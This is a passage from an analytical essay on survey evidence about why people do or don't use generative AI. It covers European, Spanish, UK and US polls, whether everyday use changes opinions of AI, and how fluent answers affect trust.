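The right-hand column comes from Eurostat's *Digital economy and society statistics* (2026) and includes people who use generative AI in the total. In the same publication, 94% of people had been online in the previous three months. Subtracting the 33% who had used generative AI leaves 61% who were online but hadn't used it, and 64% of 61% is 39%.

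This calculation also suggests that the 64% leaves out people who are offline. If Eurostat had counted them as non-users, 67% of people would be non-users, and 64% of that would be 43%, not 39%. The 14% therefore probably also leaves out the people most likely to find a chatbot difficult. This may matter, because 3% of all Europeans were offline mainly because they had no need of the internet and 2% mainly because they found it difficult, which makes difficulty nearly as common a reason as lack of need among offline people.

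The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, reports that 39% of people "who haven't yet used generative AI tools" felt no need for them, but nearly two-thirds of non-users gave this reason. The platform's four percentages add up to only 56%, which would leave 44% of non-users with some unnamed reason. The columns are easy to confuse because Eurostat publishes the reasons for three populations. EIGE's *Individuals*, a copy of the dataset held by the European Institute for Gender Equality, lists them as all individuals, recent internet users, and people who haven't used generative AI.

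### Spain, and how the question changes the answer

Spain's statistics office, INE, runs the Spanish part of the same survey. Its *Survey on Equipment and Use of Information and Communication Technologies* (2025), conducted by telephone and online between 31 March and 13 July 2025, found that 37.9% of people aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI. Among non-users, 67.1% said that generative AI wasn't necessary, 43.8% had concerns about privacy, security or protection, 43.4% didn't know how to use the tools, 24.7% didn't know they existed, and 27.8% had other reasons. These percentages add up to about 207%, so non-users gave about two reasons each on average.

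Lack of need has almost the same share in both sets of figures, but the share who didn't know how is three times as high in Spain as in the EU. Much of that difference could come from the form of the question alone. Suppose there are ten non-users:

| People | Reasons they have | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | No need | No need |
| 3 | No need, and don't know how | No need |
| 1 | Don't know how | Don't know how |
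| 2 | Privacy | Privacy |

Suppose a pollster asks ten people why they don't use AI. If asked for their main reason, seven say they have no need for it and one says he doesn't know how to use it. If asked for every reason, seven still say they have no need, but four say they don't know how. The share citing difficulty rises from 10% to 40%, although nobody has changed their mind.

Both results are correct, but they have different uses. The one person who names difficulty as his main reason is the most likely to start using a simpler tool. It would remove one obstacle for the other three who don't know how to use AI, but they would still see no reason to start. A library planning lessons should count all four, because they would all need teaching if they ever wanted to use AI, while a company that expects a simpler design to bring in new customers should count only the person who names difficulty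 as his main reason.

There must be many people in Spain like those three. The share of non-users who said generative AI wasn't necessary and the share who said they didn't know how to use it add up to 110.5%, so at least 10.5% gave both reasons. The true overlap is probably larger.

Comparing Spain's 43.4% with the EU's 14% exaggerates the effect of the question, though, because Spaniards differ from other Europeans. A fair comparison would set the 43.4% against Spain's own answers to the question about the main reason. The Dutch bank ING's *AI monthly* (2026) compares eurozone countries on that question, which allows only one reason, and reports that Spain had the highest shares of people who didn't know how to use the tools and who didn't know they existed. Lack of need was still the most common main reason in Spain, as in every other eurozone country.

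Fundación BBVA's *Estudio sobre actitudes hacia la Inteligencia Artificial en España* (2026), a telephone poll of 2,000 adults in January 2026, found that 19% had not heard of chatbots. Forty-five percent said they understood what AI is poorly or not at all. People who have never heard of chatbots can hardly know how to use one, so many of INE's respondents may have said both that they didn't know the tools existed and that they didn't know how to use them. If everyone who gave the first answer also gave the second, only about 19% of Spain's non-users knew that the tools existed but not how to use them.

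Non-users' reasons vary with education. Among those who hadn't finished primary school, 58.9% didn't know how to use the tools and 56.2% said they weren't necessary. This was the only education level at which not knowing how to use them was the most common reason, but the group is small, so the order could easily be due to chance. Among non-users with a doctorate, 33.1% didn't know how to use the tools and 75.9% said they weren't necessary. Not knowing how was also far more common among pensioners (52.5%) than among students (23.4%).

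The share of people who cite privacy depends even more on the question. It was the main reason for only 7% of non-users in the EU, but 43.8% of Spain's non-users mentioned it. In a Eurobarometer survey from February and March 2026, covered in HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly*, 39% cited privacy or data protection as a barrier to using the tools more. For many people, worry about what happens to their data doesn't seem to be what keeps them from using AI.

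### The United Kingdom

The most recent of these surveys is DSIT's, which covered 30,698 UK adults. According to the DSIT questionnaire, the polling company Verian carried it out. Verian sent letters to 83,694 addresses, inviting up to four adults at each to answer online. It also posted paper questionnaires to some homes, particularly in the most deprived areas and where it expected everyone to be 65 or over. About one in five of the adults at these addresses took part.

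When people rated their own digital skills, 76% said they could complete most digital tasks without difficulty, 15% could do some but struggled with harder ones, 3% could do only basic tasks and often needed help, and 2% struggled with most tasks. Only 13% of people aged 85 or over said they could do most tasks without difficulty. The figure was 59% for disabled people and 82% for non-disabled people.

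Fifty-nine percent had used generative AI in the previous three months. The share was at least 75% in every age group under 45, but 18% among people aged 75 to 84 and 8% among those aged 85 or over. Part of the age gap, like the gap between graduates and people with no qualifications, may reflect something else, such as having a job that involves writing.

Weak digital skills can't explain all of this. Even if everyone who had used generative AI could do most digital tasks without difficulty, another 17% of adults could do those tasks but hadn't used it. That is at least two in five non-users. Feeling unskilled doesn't always stop people either. Among generative AI users aged 75 to 84 who answered online, only 19% said they could at least use common AI tools efficiently.

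DSIT let non-users give more than one reason for not using AI. Forty-four percent preferred to do things without it, 33% were worried about privacy or security, 32% felt they didn't know enough about AI to use it, and 31% worried that it might not be accurate. The most common reason is ambiguous, because a plumber who gets on well enough without AI could choose it, and so could a translator who disapproves of AI.

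Only people who answered online saw this question, because the paper questionnaire left it out. They made up 86% of the non-users. The other 14% were probably older, poorer and less confident on average, given where Verian sent the paper version. The share of all non-users who felt they knew too little about AI would be about 28% if none of the paper respondents felt that way, and about 42% if all of them did. A preference for doing things without AI would almost certainly still come first, but knowing too little, which came third, could easily be second.

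Many more people worry about AI's accuracy than refuse to use it for that reason. Among all adults, 74% saw inaccurate information as a risk of AI and 59% had used generative AI. This means at least 33% of adults, more than half of all users, both saw this risk and had used generative AI. The worry seems to stop people mainly when they also see little to gain from AI.

The most common reason people gave for not using the internet was lacking the skills or knowledge (39%), ahead of preferring to do things in person or by telephone (35%), having someone else who could do online tasks for them (31%) and worrying about scams or harmful content (30%). Some of those who answered were already online and wanted to go online more. Among people aged 65 or over, 17% were offline and didn't want to go online, while only 2% were offline but wanted to. People who lack the skills to use a technology may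 also not want to use it, and teaching them the skills won't necessarily change that.

### Whether "no need" means no need

If nearly two-thirds of the EU's non-users really don't need generative AI, easier tools will win over few of them. But the ING economists argue that some may not know what the tools could do, and suggest that non-users may need to hear more about practical uses. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a way for students to cheat on essays will say she doesn't need one, and may not realise it could explain a hospital letter in plain words.

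The way people answer surveys may also inflate the figure. "There was no need" was the first answer in Eurostat's model questionnaire, and people filling in a form tend to favour answers near the top. Saying this to an interviewer is also more comfortable than saying "I didn't know how". Like the woman who writes four letters a year, some people who give this answer have a small need but think the tool is too much trouble.

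On the other hand, people who say they don't need AI may be right. The British users who answered online mostly used generative AI to write or edit documents (58%), for work (46%), and to create or edit images, video or sound (40%). Their most common motive was to save time (65%). A retired plumber writes few documents, has no employer and may have time to spare, so it is sensible for him to say he doesn't need AI. The ING economists themselves acknowledge that many practical uses may not yet be fully developed, in which case people are right not to see them.

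The Spanish figures give some support to this reply. If people said "no need" mainly out of ignorance, one would expect the answer to become rarer with education, but it becomes more common. Among non-users who work in computing, who should know the tools best, 75.5% appear to have said that generative AI wasn't necessary, a higher share than among non-users in general. This assumes that INE's table swapped the labels for computing workers and all other workers, as it appears to have done, since it shows 11.8 million non-users in computing jobs and only 160,507 in all other jobs.

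This evidence has weaknesses. In the EU, 49% of highly educated people had used generative AI, compared with 22% of those with little or no formal education, and the people with the most use for it probably started first. The highly educated people who still don't use it may therefore be mainly those with little use for it, and they would often answer "no need" however much they knew about the tools. Some answers are also hard to believe, since 13.5% of the group that seems to be computing workers said they didn't know generative AI tools existed. Some people must have answered carelessly or misunderstood the question.

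Some people also use AI without counting themselves as users. DSIT classed anyone who used only a voice assistant or a robot vacuum cleaner as a non-user of generative AI, which would include the retired teacher. Attwenger acknowledges that Eurostat's respondents might not recognise AI assistants or AI-powered search as generative AI tools. Someone who reads the AI summary above their search results every day could truthfully tell Eurostat that they did not need generative AI, meaning that they had never sought it out.

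Pollsters could learn more by asking non-users what they think a chatbot can do before asking why they don't use one. If a plumber mentioned letters, recipes and advice about a faulty boiler, and still said he had no need for a chatbot, there would be little reason to doubt him. If he could think only of school essays, the interviewer could describe other uses and ask again.

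## Whether everyday use makes people more favourable

Surveys show that people who use AI have a better opinion of it than people who don't, but this difference alone doesn't show that using AI changed anyone's mind. Some people who say they have no need for a chatbot will end up using one anyway, because a grandson sets it up or an employer installs it. We can't tell from the difference alone whether they will like AI more afterwards.

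Familiarity with AI means having used it, whether or not one understands how it works. The retired teacher is familiar with AI because she has talked to a voice assistant every day for years, although she couldn't say how it recognises her words. A philosophy lecturer who has read three books about neural networks but never opened a chatbot understands AI without being familiar with it. Pollsters use the word more loosely. Gallup bases its report that Americans have become more familiar with AI on a six-point rise in self-rated knowledge since 2024, but people can come to feel knowledgeable just by reading newspapers.

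### Users and non-users

In April 2025, interviewers for Quinnipiac University telephoned a random sample of 1,562 US adults. They asked how often people used tools such as ChatGPT, and whether AI would do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives. The results, in percent:

| Use of AI tools | Share of adults | More good | More harm | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very often | 16 | 74 | 17 | 8 |
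| Sometimes | 25 | 50 | 33 | 18 |
| Rarely | 26 | 28 | 56 | 15 |
| Never | 33 | 20 | 57 | 24 |

Using AI may make people more favourable to it. For example, a woman who thought chatbots were for cheating on essays might think better of AI after asking one to explain a hospital letter.

But people who already liked AI may have tried it sooner and used it more. Age, education and work may also affect both use and opinion. A lawyer in a large firm, for example, has documents to summarise, an employer who pays for the tool and little reason to worry about money. She would probably use AI often and be optimistic about it even if using it had no effect on her opinion.

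In this poll, adults in richer households used AI more often and were more optimistic about it. In households with more than $200,000 a year, 35% of adults used AI tools very often and 60% expected more good than harm from AI. In households with less than $50,000, the figures were 10% and 26%. But income can't fully explain the link between use and optimism. If it did, the share of optimists in each row of the table would be between 26% and 60%, because each row is a mixture of richer and poorer people. The actual shares run from 20% to 74%. Income, age, education and type of job might together produce a range that wide, and so might a tendency for people who like AI to use it more.

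*Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport* (2026) describes a Pew survey analysis that adjusts for age, education, income, politics and several other characteristics. The researchers still treat their result as non-causal, because such adjustments can't account for whether people already liked AI before they started using it.

### When the group of users changes

Comparing users in one year with users in the next doesn't show whether use changes opinions, because the group of users changes. Suppose 30 people in a town use AI, and 21 of them (70%) are favourable to it. Over the next year another 30 start using it, of whom 9 (30%) are favourable. The town now has 60 users, 30 of them favourable, so the favourable share has fallen from 70% to 50% though nobody has changed their mind. Someone who saw only the two percentages might conclude that using AI makes people less favourable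 to it.

The people who still don't use AI will also look less favourable to it. Suppose 4 of the remaining 40 are favourable, or 10%. Before the newcomers started using AI, 13 of the 70 non-users were favourable, or 19%. The favourable share has fallen a lot in both groups, yet the town has 34 favourable adults in both years.

Something like this is probably happening in the United States. SurveyMonkey's *AI Sentiment study* (2026), which doesn't use a random sample, found that 40% of adults used AI daily or weekly in the third quarter of 2026, up from 31% a year earlier. The growth in that quarter came mainly from middle-aged and older people. In Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll, 30% of baby boomers expected more good than harm from AI, compared with 47% of the youngest generation, so new users of that age would have made users less favourable on average. By March 2026 the two generations were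 much closer, at 33% and 36%, so the new users' age would matter less.

Users can become more favourable on average when use falls. Between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two rounds of interviews in 2026, the share who used AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16%, perhaps because schools and colleges had closed for the summer. Heavy users, who had used AI many times or almost daily in the past month, fell from 38% of adults to 34%. The share of heavy users who saw AI's impact on the country as positive rose from 23% to 29%, while the share who saw it as negative fell from 34% to 29%. Lukewarm users may simply have left the group, which would make the remaining users more favourable on average.

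That can't explain everything in the survey, because people who stop using AI should make the non-users a little more favourable on average, but the share of non-users expecting a negative impact rose from 46% to 54%. The two groups of non-users had only 195 and 253 people, so the rise could be due to chance. Grouping people by how much they used AI in the spring, then comparing the same groups in the summer, would show whether heavy users had changed their minds.

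### Rising use and souring views

Polls of all adults are a better guide to whether opinion has changed, because their average doesn't shift just because people move between groups, such as from non-users to users. In the United States, use has risen since 2025, while opinion has mostly become less favourable or stayed the same.

Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac University that they had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%. The share using it to analyse data rose from 17% to 27%, and the share using it to create images rose from 16% to 24%. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives fell from 38% to 34%, while the share expecting more harm rose by 11 points. The pollsters also report that the share who had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%, but that comparison is less reliable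 because interviewers offered "never" as an answer in 2025, whereas people had to volunteer it in 2026.

Other random samples also show that use has grown. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey from February 2026 in which about half of adults used chatbots. The Next Web (2026) gives the share as 49%, up from about a third in 2024. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that daily personal use rose from 15% to 21% between April and November 2025, while the share who never used AI fell from about half to 38%. In a March 2026 Ipsos survey for the research group Epoch AI, half of adults had used an AI service in the past week. Epoch AI has since begun a monthly tracker, also with a random sample, but its first wave, in October, worded several questions differently from the March poll, so the two don't form a reliable trend (Epoch AI, *Polling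 on AI usage*, 2026).

Polls by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, have found milder opinions of AI. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) reports a December 2025 survey of 1,000 registered voters from an opt-in panel, 49% of whom had a favourable view of AI. In October 2026, 46% had a favourable view and 45% an unfavourable one, while the share using AI at least weekly had risen from 49% to 56% (Navigator Research, *Americans Are Divided on AI*, 2026).

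| Poll | Sample | Use | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, April 2025 to March 2026 | Random | Have used AI for research: 37% to 51% | More harm than good in daily life: 44% to 55% |
| Pew Research Center, 2024 to 2026 | Random | Use chatbots: about a third to 49% | More concerned than excited: between 50% and 52% throughout |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, early 2026 to summer 2026 | Random, mostly the same people | Use AI almost every day: 22% to 16% | Negative impact on the country: 42% to 39%, within the margin of error |
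| Navigator Research, December 2025 to October 2026 | Opt-in panel in December | Use AI at least weekly: 49% to 56% | Favourable to AI: 49% to 46% |

Using AI could still make people more favourable to it despite these trends, because the extra use in a single year could have raised the national average only slightly. Suppose that, after April 2025, 14% of adults had moved from using AI rarely to using it sometimes, and had adopted the views of those who already used it sometimes. The share of all adults expecting more good than harm would have risen by 0.14 × (50 − 28), or about three points. Bad news could easily outweigh that. The share of Americans expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70% between the two Quinnipiac polls, and people can expect job losses without having had a bad experience with a chatbot.

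Evidence from young adults complicates the idea that using AI makes people more favourable to it. In April 2025, 26% of the generation born from 1997 on used AI tools very often, compared with 8% of baby boomers. Yet Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Their opinion might have worsened even more if they hadn't used AI, but using it clearly didn't prevent the decline.

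Opinion has also improved at times. In Gallup's surveys, the share of all adults who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Use grew in both periods, so growth in use alone can't explain both the improvement and the reversal.

Opinion of AI also improved over a shorter period in autumn 2026, from 42% favourable and 51% unfavourable in Navigator's September poll to 46% and 45% in October. Few people can have become regular users in a month, so politics is a more likely cause. President Trump had held a summit with technology companies a few weeks earlier, and Republicans moved from 47% favourable and 48% unfavourable to 54% and 39%. Chance may also have contributed, since the four-point rise in favourable views would be within the margin of error even for a random sample of 1,000.

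### Liking a tool and approving of AI

A person can like the chatbot on her phone and still think AI is bad for the country. In April 2026, YouGov had an AI interviewer talk to 1,184 American adults who had chosen to take part. It asked what they would say to the leaders of the biggest AI companies, then asked each person up to a dozen questions, adapted to their earlier answers. Software sorted the conversations into 13 themes and scored the sentiment of each out of 10.

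Everyday use was the most common theme, discussed by 63% of the interviewees, and it scored 6.6. A woman over 55 described using an Amazon Echo for shopping lists and ChatGPT to make sense of a medical report. Health and science, which 18% brought up, also scored 6.6, and no other theme scored above 6. The accuracy of information scored 3.5. The intentions of AI companies (raised in 32% of interviews) and the effect on jobs (29%) each scored 3.3. A woman aged 25 to 34 said of the companies, "I do not trust them to make decisions not influenced by profits."

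The interviewees don't represent the public. People who dislike AI would probably be less willing to chat with an AI interviewer, which may have made everyday use look more popular than it is. The opening question also invited people to think about their experiences of using AI, which probably explains why most of them did. The scores describe themes rather than individual people, so those who praised their own chatbots might not be the same people who criticised the companies.

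The random surveys show that many people hold both views. In Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll, 74% of people who used AI very often expected it to do more good than harm in their daily lives, but 56% were uncomfortable with AI screening health insurance claims, so at least 30% must have held both views. Only 19% thought the people and organisations leading AI development represented their interests, while 31% thought they didn't.

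The Annenberg surveys asked about AI's effects on 13 areas of life over the next ten years. Heavy users were much more hopeful than non-users about some of these areas and no more hopeful about others. The table gives the percentages expecting a positive and a negative effect:

| Area | Heavy users: positive | Heavy users: negative | Non-users: positive | Non-users: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
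| Medical research (early 2026) | 72 | 10 | 31 | 27 |
| Education and skills (summer 2026) | 44 | 31 | 14 | 49 |
| Jobs (summer 2026) | 16 | 57 | 7 | 58 |
| Privacy and data security (summer 2026) | 7 | 69 | 6 | 68 |

Heavy users and non-users have practically identical views on privacy. Similar shares, 60% of heavy users and 64% of non-users, also opposed new data centres in their area. If using AI makes people more favourable, the effect doesn't seem to extend to the parts of AI they can't judge from their own screens. If people who like AI use it more instead, their liking evidently doesn't extend to what companies do with their data.

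People also judge AI companies more harshly than AI. In July 2026, 23% of people in battleground congressional districts had a favourable view of AI companies and 65% an unfavourable one, according to Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026). Some people who dislike AI still use it. In Navigator's October poll, 35% of those with an unfavourable view of AI reported using it, apparently at least weekly, which would be about 16% of everyone polled.

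Familiarity can lower support as well as raise it. *Adopting AI* (2023), by Michael Horowitz and colleagues, used representative surveys of US adults from 2018 and 2020 to study support for self-driving cars, autonomous surgery, autonomous weapons and automated cyber defence. People with familiarity and expertise in AI and similar technologies were more likely to support each of these except the weapons. People who already let someone else drive them, through ride-sharing apps, were more positive about self-driving cars. But people were less supportive when the technology would take over tasks they were used to doing themselves.

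That study involves two kinds of familiarity, one with AI and the other with the task. The retired teacher, who wrote school reports for thirty years, might welcome a chatbot's help with a tax form, which she has never understood, but object to one writing school reports, however often she had used it. Horowitz and colleagues' measure also combines familiarity and expertise, and people in both surveys answered questions about technologies that few of them had used, such as autonomous surgery. Like the polls above, the surveys can't show that familiarity caused the support.

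### Giving people AI and following them

Researchers could settle whether using AI changes people's attitudes to it by deciding at random who uses it and then asking everyone what they think of it. A few recent studies have come close to doing this.

In the summer of 2024, Chandra and colleagues ran a five-week experiment, reported in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025). They asked 89 people to use an assigned chatbot (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi) for at least ten minutes a day, for things like talking through personal struggles and managing stress. Another 60 people used AI as they normally would. The people with assigned chatbots reported feeling more attached to them and more satisfied.

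A year later, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, surveyed 114 of the same people. On a five-point scale of positive attitudes to AI, the former chatbot group averaged 3.71 and the others 3.55. On a scale of negative attitudes, the averages were 3.21 and 3.11 respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with so few people, the published statistics are compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.15 points in positive attitudes to a gain of almost half a point.

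People in the two groups combined seem to have felt less strongly about AI, both for and against, by the end of that year. Positive attitudes fell from 3.90 to 3.65 and negative ones from 3.54 to 3.17, while self-rated dependence on AI rose slightly. AI may have become ordinary to them as they relied on it more, but there was also plenty of news about AI that year that could have changed their attitudes.

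The experiment provides little evidence about first-time users. Its comparison group could use AI freely, so it tested the effect of extra use. That extra use was also of a special kind, daily conversations about one's feelings. Both groups began with fairly positive attitudes, averaging 3.84 among those who took part in the follow-up.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Researchers assigned them to different topics, and to text or one of two kinds of voice. Beforehand, the researchers asked whether people would choose AI or a human for talking about personal issues. The paper reports that the support was better only for people who had chosen AI, but that preferences shifted even among those who hadn't. The trial had no comparison group that didn't use ChatGPT.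 A preference about whom to confide in is also closer to acceptance of one use than to an opinion of AI in general.

Ordinary office work gives a less flattering result. Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh (2026), in *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption*, studied a 2025 pilot at North Carolina's Department of Transportation. Employees took one to two hours of compulsory training, then used Microsoft 365 Copilot in programs such as Word and Outlook for eight weeks, with weekly lessons and office hours. About half had little or no experience of ChatGPT, and 81% had little or none of Copilot. The researchers analysed the answers of 124 employees who completed surveys before and after, on a five-point scale:

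| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness | 3.85 | 3.62 | −0.23 |
| Perceived ease of use | 3.60 | 3.69 | +0.09 |
| Intention to use | 3.80 | 3.88 | +0.08 |
| Trust | 3.20 | 3.24 | +0.04 |

After eight weeks of practice and training, employees found Copilot about as easy to use as they had expected and less useful than they had hoped, though they still intended to use it. Fewer of them worried about accuracy and privacy than before, but more worried about jobs and skills. Only the fall in perceived usefulness was statistically significant.

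Shoghli and colleagues interpret the fall using a theory that people decide whether to keep using a technology by comparing their experience with their expectations. Someone who expected little may be pleasantly surprised, and someone who expected a lot may be let down. The individual results fit this theory. The researchers had sorted employees into 35 sceptics, 70 cautiously positive employees and 19 champions. Forty percent of the sceptics moved up a group, and 68% of the champions moved down.

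But the same pattern would appear if Copilot had no effect on anyone. People's answers vary a little from day to day, and some of the champions happened to answer on an unusually cheerful day. When they answer again, they will tend to score closer to their own average, as will people who first answered in an unusually bad mood. This is called regression to the mean, and a comparison group of employees without Copilot would have shown how much of the change to expect from it. The wording also changed between the surveys, from what Copilot "will" do to what it had done, so people may have reported their hopes in the first survey and their experiences in the second.

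None of these studies settles whether everyday use makes non-specialists more favourable to AI. The Transportation Department study had no comparison group, the people in the emotional experiments were doing something unusual, and members of the Annenberg panel chose how much to use AI. A better study would recruit people who had never used a chatbot, give half of them access and a little help for several months, and ask all of them about the tool and about AI in general. If access improved people's opinion of the tool but not of AI in general, that would match what polls of frequent users suggest.

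### AI that arrives unasked

The people in these studies knew that they were using AI. Many people encounter AI without asking for it, in summaries above their search results, phone features added by updates, and customer service lines. Others use it without recognising it. According to The Next Web's account of Pew's findings, 37% of Americans use smartwatches and 35% use smart speakers, without necessarily thinking of them as AI.

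People can become familiar with AI they don't recognise without their opinion of AI improving. If a retired teacher doesn't know that her voice assistant is AI, ten years of satisfactory weather forecasts from it won't improve her opinion of AI. When a new AI feature gets in her way, however, it is usually labelled as AI. She may therefore blame AI when it fails but not credit it when it works, and her opinion could get worse even if most of the AI she used worked well.

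Polls suggest that unrequested AI annoys people. In Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future*, respondents complained of having AI forced on them through search engines and built-in features. Of those who said AI had changed their lives, 37% called the change mostly negative and 33% mostly positive. MediaPost's *Americans Like AI At Work, Distrust It In Ads* describes an Ipsos poll in which people were becoming more favourable to AI as a work tool but remained wary of it in advertisements and search results. This difference may be due to the task rather than the lack of choice, since people have other reasons to distrust advertisements. But YouGov's interviewees were open to using AI more if it stayed optional, and the month-long ChatGPT trial also suggests that choice matters.

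People have the least choice about using AI in customer service. One patient of the doctor's surgery described earlier hates its AI telephone line but rings it every month because there is no other number. A pollster would count her as a regular user. If more surgeries, banks and councils replace their staff with such lines, more people will use AI without wanting to. The average opinion of AI among users will then fall, both because these reluctant users are included and because some of them will have come to like AI less.

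The keenest people are the first to use chatbots, but people don't choose to be the first to get AI features they didn't ask for, such as new search summaries. Companies often introduce these features to some customers before others, so researchers could survey both groups during the gap to see how a feature affected opinions of AI, including those of people who would never have tried it. They would have to count everyone who was given the feature, even those who switched it off, because otherwise the comparison would leave out the people who disliked it most.

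## Whether ease of use earns trust

People who use AI often, by choice or not, still have to decide how much to rely on it. Suppose the retired teacher gives in and tries a chatbot. Her grandson is coming to stay for the summer, and she asks whether she will lose the council tax discount she gets for living alone. The chatbot answers that she will keep it as long as his main home is elsewhere. She doesn't ring the council to check, but when a pollster calls that evening, she says she doesn't trust AI.

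Her behaviour and her opinion are compatible. Reliance means acting on what a system produces, and she relied on the answer. Trust means being willing to depend on something without being able to check everything it does, and she may not feel that way about AI at all. Perhaps an hour on hold with the council seemed worse than a small risk. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of how readers judge research summaries, also treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and separates both from trustworthiness, a quality of the system. A chatbot deserves trust on a subject if its answers there are usually right, whatever the teacher thinks or does.

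The pollster also didn't say what she was supposed to trust. She may trust this answer because it matches what a neighbour told her, but not the chatbot, whose next answer could be wrong. She may think the chatbot is good but expect the company behind it to misuse what she types. Or she may distrust the company but trust the law to stop it. Making the chatbot easier to use could plausibly change her trust in it and its answers, but it's harder to see how it would change her opinion of a regulator.

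Many people use AI regularly without being willing to trust it. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) report an online survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, which the University of Melbourne ran with the accounting firm KPMG between November 2024 and January 2025. They asked how willing people were to rely on AI's output and to share information with it. Forty-six percent were willing to trust AI, 19% were neither willing nor unwilling, and 35% were unwilling. Yet 66% used AI regularly, so at least 20% were regular users who weren't willing to trust it. More people thought AI systems were accurate and helpful (65%) than thought they were safe and ethical (52%).

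Employees who used AI at work often relied on it carelessly. Of these employees, 66% had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% had made mistakes because of AI. The 66% includes 24% who had done so only rarely, some of whom may have just had a chatbot reword an unimportant email. The survey is probably a poor guide to the least confident people, since everyone answered online and half had a university education.

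Too little trust can do as much harm as too much. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its output. A sensible goal is therefore to match trust to a system's reliability.

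### The argument for easy tools

Someone who wants the public to trust AI could reason like this:

1. If a tool is easy, more people will use it.
2. People who use it will gain experience of it.
3. Experience will show them how reliable it is.
4. They will adjust their trust to what they have seen.
5. Their trust will extend to AI companies, and to AI that other people use on them.

The argument works only if all five of its steps hold. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold would be only about 33%. The argument is still attractive because, if it is right, people will find out whether AI tools are good and trust them only if they are.

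Ease of use leads some people to use AI, but most European non-users say they don't need it, and a simpler tool doesn't give them a reason to start. Companies now also increase use by putting AI where people already are, for instance above search results. This removes a choice, and people who feel pushed into using something may not come to trust it.

Using a tool does not always give people the experience they need to judge it. If the teacher asks the chatbot for poems and recipes for a year, she learns that it is good at those. She learns little about how well it handles tax or medicine, because a chatbot can do one task very well and fail at another that looks no harder. People who use AI for many things probably have more chance to learn where it fails than someone who uses it for three.

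The third step is the weakest, because people learn how reliable a tool is only if they find out when it is wrong. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers are wrong and a user notices a fifth of those mistakes. She sees mistakes in 2% of the answers, so she will reasonably conclude that the chatbot is right 98% of the time. Now suppose the company releases a version that writes more persuasively but is wrong 15% of the time, and she notices only a tenth of its mistakes. She sees mistakes in 1.5% of the answers and thinks the chatbot has improved.

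Users discover some of a chatbot's mistakes without checking, as when a cake fails to rise or the council sends a letter back. They also hear about mistakes from friends and newspapers. But bad advice about a pension may take twenty years to show, and a patient who recovers slowly can't tell whether different advice would have helped her recover faster.

### Why fluent answers feel reliable

People notice few of a chatbot's mistakes partly because the answers are well written. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) describes research showing that people often treat ease of reading as a sign of truth. This used to be a fairly good shortcut, because writing a clear page about tax took effort and some knowledge of tax. With generative AI, people can produce a clear page about anything with almost no effort.

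Suppose half of the advice a person comes across is right, and that 90% of the right advice is well written, compared with 30% of the wrong advice. A well-written piece of advice then has a 75% chance of being right. If a chatbot writes everything well, that chance falls to 50%, and someone who still trusts good writing as much as before will be 25 percentage points too confident. An accountant can check the figures in a chatbot's answer, but a person who doesn't know the subject has little besides the style to judge it by.

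*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators became worse at spotting chatbots' errors as the answers became more plausible and fluent. People also trusted answers more when they contained phrases such as "I am sure", and when they were longer, even if they were less accurate. Chatbots tend to write at length. In a persuasion experiment described in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the typical message had 237 characters from an AI adviser and 56 from a human one.

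Misplaced trust in AI has its most serious consequences in medicine. *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), a study of how diabetes patients and doctors judge AI's health advice, describes a "fluency illusion" in which people take good language as a sign of authority and act without checking. One participant said an answer "might sound professional" but leave out the context that makes it safe. The doctors thought AI was useful for education, but none accepted it as a clinical authority.

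An AI label can lower trust, the opposite effect to fluency. In one experiment cited in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, people thought news headlines were less accurate when they had an AI label, even if the headlines were true or written by a human. So a person may believe what AI writes even if she distrusts AI when somebody mentions it. This could explain the teacher's answer to the pollster, who asked her about AI in general rather than about her council tax.

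### Whether people adjust their trust

Trust in AI fell as more people used it, the opposite of what we would expect if experience made people trust it more. Gillespie and colleagues compared 17 countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, with the same countries two years later. The share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, but the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%. The share who thought it trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%, and the share who were worried about it rose from 49% to 62%.

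The researchers think that people became more careful because they had seen what AI could and couldn't do. If so, experience with AI lowered people's trust over these two years. The figures are national averages, though, so they don't show whether the people who started using AI were the ones who lost trust in it. Bad news about AI could also have lowered trust. And people surveyed in 2022 may have had quite different things in mind from those surveyed later, since few had used a chatbot like ChatGPT.

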